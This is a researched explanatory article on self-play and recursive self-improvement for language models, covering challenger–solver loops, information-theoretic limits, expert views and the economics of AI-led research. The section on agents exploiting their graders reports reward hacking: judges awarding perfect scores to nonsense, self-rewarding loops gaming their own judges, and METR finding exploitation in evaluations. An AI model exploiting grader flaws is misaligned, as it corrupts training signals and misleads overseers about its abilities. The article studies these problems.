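Even with the guide, the loop depends on people. The researchers read generated problems during a long trial run and revised the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from an OpenAI model to teach it the right format. The guide's standards then stayed fixed, and Bailey and colleagues expect fixed standards to be inadequate for the hardest problems.

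According to the fitted curve, the method would still plateau, leaving about a third of the targets unsolved however long the run continued. The curve's form assumes a ceiling, but the fit could have placed it near 100%. Some of the remaining targets may be impossible to prove because they were mistranslated into Lean, although the researchers used another model to remove such cases.

### Variety and outside information

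Other remedies are meant to keep the problems varied. *R-Diverse* attributes the decline of systems such as R-Zero to a "Diversity Illusion". R-Zero penalises similar questions only within one batch, so the challenger can return to the same types of question in later rounds. Questions can also look different but require the same reasoning, as when a problem about trains and one about water tanks lead to the same equation. *R-Diverse* therefore stores past questions, penalises repeats across rounds, and compares questions by the skills they require instead of their wording.

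A one-class classifier, trained only on past questions, could serve a similar purpose by giving a higher novelty reward to questions unlike them. But unusual questions aren't necessarily useful. The long "or" statements in Lean would have seemed novel when they first appeared, so a novelty reward might have encouraged them. Rewarding novelty or variety also doesn't correct wrong labels.

Corpus grounding brings in new information from documents. In SPICE, which Bo Liu and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2025, the challenger reads a document and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The solver answers without seeing the document. The answer key comes from outside the model, and new documents can supply facts the model had not learned. However, the method is no longer data-free, and its labels can be wrong if the documents contain errors or the challenger misreads them.

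A different model can also provide outside information. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the challenger when a group of solvers, one a Llama model and the others versions of Qwen, disagree. Models from different families are less likely to make the same mistake. The method scored an average of 1.34 points higher than R-Zero on three sets of competition problems. However, it started from R-Zero's first-round solver and added another round of training, so some of this small gain may come from the extra training.

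Wei Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play evolves only when its pipeline ensures "learnable information gain". A problem has to contain something the solver doesn't already know, in a form it can learn from. A random string is full of information, but the solver can't learn anything general from it. The solver also learns nothing new from a problem it always solves. Rewarding middling difficulty is a rough way to find problems between these extremes, but the solver can still learn little from a problem that meets this test, as with the conjecturer's "or" statements.

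An exact checker remains useful in fields where one exists. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes and solves optimisation problems, and optimisation software checks its work. The model averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 69.1% without training in the solver role and 68.0% with a simple right-or-wrong reward. The more detailed feedback therefore mattered about as much as training the solver.

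Some self-play loops were still improving when their experiments ended. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that reason about images. Its 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising in the fifth. Five rounds is a short test, though, since R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model also improved for three rounds before declining in the fourth.

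## Why self-play has not spread to open-ended work (2024–2026)

The self-play loops that improved language models most reliably used a Python interpreter, a proof checker or the rules of a game to verify the results. Writing, research and running a business have no such check, and nobody appears to have published a self-play loop for them that kept improving as long as AlphaGo Zero did. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a gap between closed problems, which have a single precisely defined reward, and open-ended ones, which have many seemingly ill-defined rewards.

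### Go compared with running a shop

Go has five properties that suit self-play, and open-ended tasks lack most of them.

| Property | Go | Writing | Research | Running a shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | The rules give every next position | None for readers | Only where known laws suffice | None for customers |
| Cheap, fast trials | Millions of games in days | Drafts are cheap, but readers' time is not | Hours to years | Weeks to months |
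| Clear outcome | Win or loss | Readers disagree | Confirmation can take years | Profit, which also depends on luck |
| Opponent or task at the right level | A copy of the program | No opponent | Problems of unknown difficulty | Rivals of any strength |
| Fixed goal | Always the same | Varies with reader and purpose | Changes as results come in | Changes with the owner's priorities |

Suppose a developer wants to train a model by self-play to run a small online shop. No rules determine how customers respond to a price, so the developer has to estimate their behaviour or have a language model imitate them. If a 10% price rise drives away 15% of real customers but only 5% of simulated ones, revenue rises by 4.5% in the simulation (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045) and falls by 6.5% in reality (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). Training in the simulation would teach the model to raise prices, and running more simulated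 trials would not correct the mistake.

Trials in real shops would avoid this error, but they are slow. If each trial lasts three months, a thousand shops would need 1,225 years to run 4.9 million trials, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. A language model starts with a good deal of information about shops and might need far fewer trials, but even a thousandth as many would take over a year.

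Profit is also a noisy measure of skill. Suppose one pricing policy earns 2% more than another on average, but luck makes quarterly profit vary between similar shops with a standard deviation of 20%. The developer would need to try each policy in about 800 shops for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

A copy of the model could run a rival shop and would be an equal competitor at every stage. But profit also depends on customers and suppliers. The two copies might also settle on habits that real competitors don't share, as self-play programs did in seven-player Diplomacy, or learn to keep both shops' prices high.

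The goal isn't fixed either. The owner wants both profit and satisfied customers, and may care more about growth one year and cash the next. A model rewarded only for quarterly profit could raise profit by cutting the service that would have brought customers back.

Parts of the same business suit self-play much better. For example, a model can practise making the shop's website load faster because a program can measure each attempt within seconds.

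### A partial success in negotiation

Players in a negotiation game talk freely, but a program can still score the result. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) uses a game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to them. The players exchange messages, then each privately states which items they will take. If the two claims are compatible, each player scores the value of their own items, up to 10 points. Otherwise both score nothing.

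Each player's reward is *X* + λ*Y*, where *X* is its own score and *Y* is the other player's. With λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own score. With λ = 1, both players receive the same reward, and with λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

In each round, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that earned above-average rewards. They ran up to ten rounds and also had people play with the models. The table shows average scores before training and the best scores afterwards.

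| Partner | Own score (λ = 0), before | After | Shared score (λ = 1), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| A person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Unlike the private codes that programs developed in Hanabi, these gains carried over to people. But with λ = 0, the model mostly learned just to reach an agreement. At first, it often invented items or changed its own values midway. Over ten rounds of training, the share of games in which it agreed with its copy rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Dividing the average score by the agreement rate gives about 6 points per agreement both before and after training, so the deals hardly improved. With λ = 1, the same calculation gives a rise from about 10 points to 13, so the model also found better ways to divide the items. Liao and colleagues saw no sign that self-play taught strategic reasoning or negotiating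 tactics.

When self-play started from a model fine-tuned on cooperative games played by GPT-4, the model's score with people rose from 11.0 to 11.7 after one round and fell to 10.5 by the third. Without this fine-tuning, the model's score with people also began to fall before the tenth round.

Self-play failed under strict competition, where theory offers its strongest guarantees. Refusing a deal gives both players zero, so neither has a reason to accept one that favours the other, and few games produce a positive score to learn from. The models learned to reach agreements with copies of themselves but did no better against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests they routinely failed to reach agreements with people. The game was too hard for two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, which scored too rarely to improve even in the other versions.

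The experiment supports self-play for tasks with open-ended conversation, but Deal or No Deal has exact rules, trials that are easy to repeat, an immediate score and a fixed goal. In a business negotiation, neither side may know what a deal is worth until years later. SPIRAL's gains in mathematics suggest that practice at games can help with other tasks, but they are not evidence about that kind of negotiation.

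### The argument from information

A more general objection is that a model can't learn new facts about the world by processing its own output, however long it practises. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, *I(M;Y)*, measures in bits how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *M*. If a procedure computes *Z* from *Y* and has no other access to *M*, then

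$$I(M;Z) \le I(M;Y).$$

Suppose eight suppliers are equally likely to be the fastest, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A model's training data rule out four, leaving 2 bits. Delivery records could remove the remaining uncertainty. If the model instead writes a million pages comparing the four remaining suppliers, a successor that learns only from those pages will still have at least 2 bits of uncertainty.

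Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add that imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve. If a model with distribution *Q* writes the training data, a successor with distribution *R* has the expected loss

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, R).$$

The successor can reduce only the second term, which measures how far *R* is from *Q*. That term is zero when the two are equal, so the best possible imitator is an exact copy.

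Outside information can correct the model even if its share shrinks toward zero. Suppose each generation's distribution is a mixture of the true one and the previous model's. If the true share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the model's error after *t* generations is 1/(*t* + 1) of the original, which approaches zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half the original. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the stronger claim that the outside share has to stay above some minimum. This calculation ignores sampling noise, which also has to shrink quickly enough.

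AlphaZero started from rules that fit on a page and became superhuman. This is consistent with the information argument, because those rules already determine perfect play. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play without watching any games, so in the theorem's terms AlphaZero's games added no information. The games let AlphaZero use consequences of the rules that no person or earlier program had been able to work out.

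Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list that has a 1 in one unknown place and 0 everywhere else. The whole list determines where the 1 is, but how much a reader learns about its location depends on how many places they have time to inspect. With 1,024 places, inspecting none provides 0 bits about the location, inspecting half provides 5.5 bits on average, and inspecting all of them provides the full 10.

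Computation can therefore make facts implied by the data usable, but it can't supply facts about the world that the data don't settle. Mathematics resembles Go, since a theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has found the proof. The shop is different because calculation from old text may not reveal what customers will pay next month. Research falls in between. A model might infer a third finding from two published ones, but learning whether a new compound is toxic usually takes an experiment.

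The information argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. Existing text probably implies many useful conclusions that nobody has drawn, and the theorem cannot be used to estimate how much a model could improve by working them out.

Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. They accept that a neural network might do this, and they name Fable and Astra as examples of systems that already go beyond purely statistical language models. Their conclusion about current systems is therefore less pessimistic than the subtitle suggests.

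### Measuring what computation adds

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Among all programs *P* that can predict the data *X* within a time limit *T*, they look for the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log P(X)].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data given that program. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure in the data that this observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to the observer.

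Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the loss falls. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, this area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. For random data the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern it falls almost at once, so both have an epiplexity near zero. This estimate isn't rigorous. It is usually several times higher than the estimate from a stricter, slower method, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

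One test of the idea used cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off at each step according to a simple rule based on the current states of each cell and its two neighbours. Language models were given a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving, because the rule produces complex patterns that are partly predictable. The three rules are almost equally short as programs and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much learnable structure. More synthetic data may therefore help or be useless, depending on the process that generates it.

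Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is true or useful. A detailed but wrong simulation of customers could have high epiplexity and still teach the shop's model to set bad prices. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply a related idea to a self-play loop. After each round, they fit a small language model to the text the loop has just produced, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. When they ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, this difference reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and the decline began in round 9. The measure could therefore help developers decide when to stop, but like other measures of novelty, it does not measure whether the new problems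 are worth learning from.

### What prominent researchers expect

Silver and Sutton expect agents to overcome these limits by acting in the world over months or years and learning from the consequences. They argue that agents should learn this way because useful human data is running out and any fixed method of generating synthetic data will soon be too weak for an improving model. They object to rewards from people who judge an action before seeing its effect, because an agent then can't discover strategies that its judges undervalue. They prefer measurements such as exam results for a tutor or tensile strength for a materials scientist.

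They suggest a network that chooses and combines such measurements and adjusts to the user's feedback, to keep the goal in line with what the user wants. They also suggest that agents learn a model of the world for planning and correct it with new observations.

These proposals address the missing simulator, the unclear outcome and the changing goal, but they do less about slow trials. Silver and Sutton mention an agent that tries to reduce global warming and gets its reward from carbon dioxide measurements. Such an agent might wait years to see an effect and would struggle to separate its own influence from everyone else's.

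Sutton and Silver have continued to promote the idea. Sutton presented it in a talk, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), an article on a personal website. The investment shows confidence in Silver's approach but is not evidence that it works.

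In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said he considered self-play a powerful idea and expected a version for language models, perhaps with one model setting ever harder problems for another. But he thought nobody had yet made it work convincingly. One reason he gave was that a model's answers may look fine individually but cover only a small part of the possible range, so training on them narrows the model further. He also criticised reinforcement learning for drawing very little information from each attempt. If an agent writes a 10,000-token report and is told only whether it was good or bad, it receives at most one bit of information about all the choices it made.

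Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder and now head of Safe Superintelligence, discussed self-play on the same podcast in November 2025. It had attracted him because it uses computing power to train models without new data. But he considered the traditional form, in which agents compete, too narrow because it mainly develops skills such as negotiation and strategy. He saw debates between models, and systems where one model looks for mistakes in another's work, as its successors. His larger concern was that models generalise much worse than people do.

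The negotiation experiment only partly supports Sutskever's view, because GPT-3.5 improved at a task he considered suitable but showed no sign of learning tactics. The test was also small and used an old model. The main disagreement is about what holds models back. Silver and Sutton emphasise the source of the reward, while Karpathy and Sutskever doubt that current models learn well enough from the experience they get.

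### Agents that exploit their graders

When a task has no clear outcome, developers often have a program or another model grade the work, which invites reward hacking. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of earning full marks through a flaw in the grader, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a thousand attempts will do so. Training then makes the model more likely to exploit the flaw again.

Karpathy described a training run in which a model serving as judge gave perfect scores to answers that broke down into nonsense syllables. Chen and colleagues report in their survey of recursive self-improvement that self-rewarding loops exploit their own judges, and that automated research systems write fluent papers whose claims fail closer checks. Exploitation also affects tests of finished agents. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, encountered exploitation when it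 tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and did not consider its estimates robust.

Zenil and colleagues observe that models have made proposals extremely easy to generate, so the difficulty is now deciding which ones are good. More capable models may also be better at finding flaws in a grader. In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, people still check the results, even where a program generates the training signal.

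### AI systems that do AI research

An AI system can also improve its successors without training them on its output. For example, an agent can change how the next model learns by writing faster training code or finding a better algorithm.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who leads the work, not how much faster research goes, so it can't show whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

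Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate this. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI capability on research} \times \text{effect of better algorithms on capability} > 1.$$

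They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of better algorithms on it at about 6.5. The remaining elasticity, which is the proportional gain in research productivity from each additional point on the index, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

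Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have compounded to a ninefold gain. The researchers consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

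This conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so the latest points may have been worth more. The threshold is also uncertain, and would double to about 31% if the return to research were 0.5 instead of 1.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from broad ones that matter across the economy. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first because a program can check the results. Making a training program run faster has a measurable outcome, like a game of Go, but choosing which research question to pursue does not. Models may also be improving at research judgement. In an Anthropic comparison they cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for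 Claude models from 2025. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research, however good the ideas are.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) independently arrives at a closely related condition, that the feedback from each advance must outweigh the growing difficulty of the next. It also concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that this condition is met. A company can speed up progress by spending more, even if the feedback from its models is no stronger. Strong feedback may also not be visible at first, because a better model needs time to contribute to its successor.
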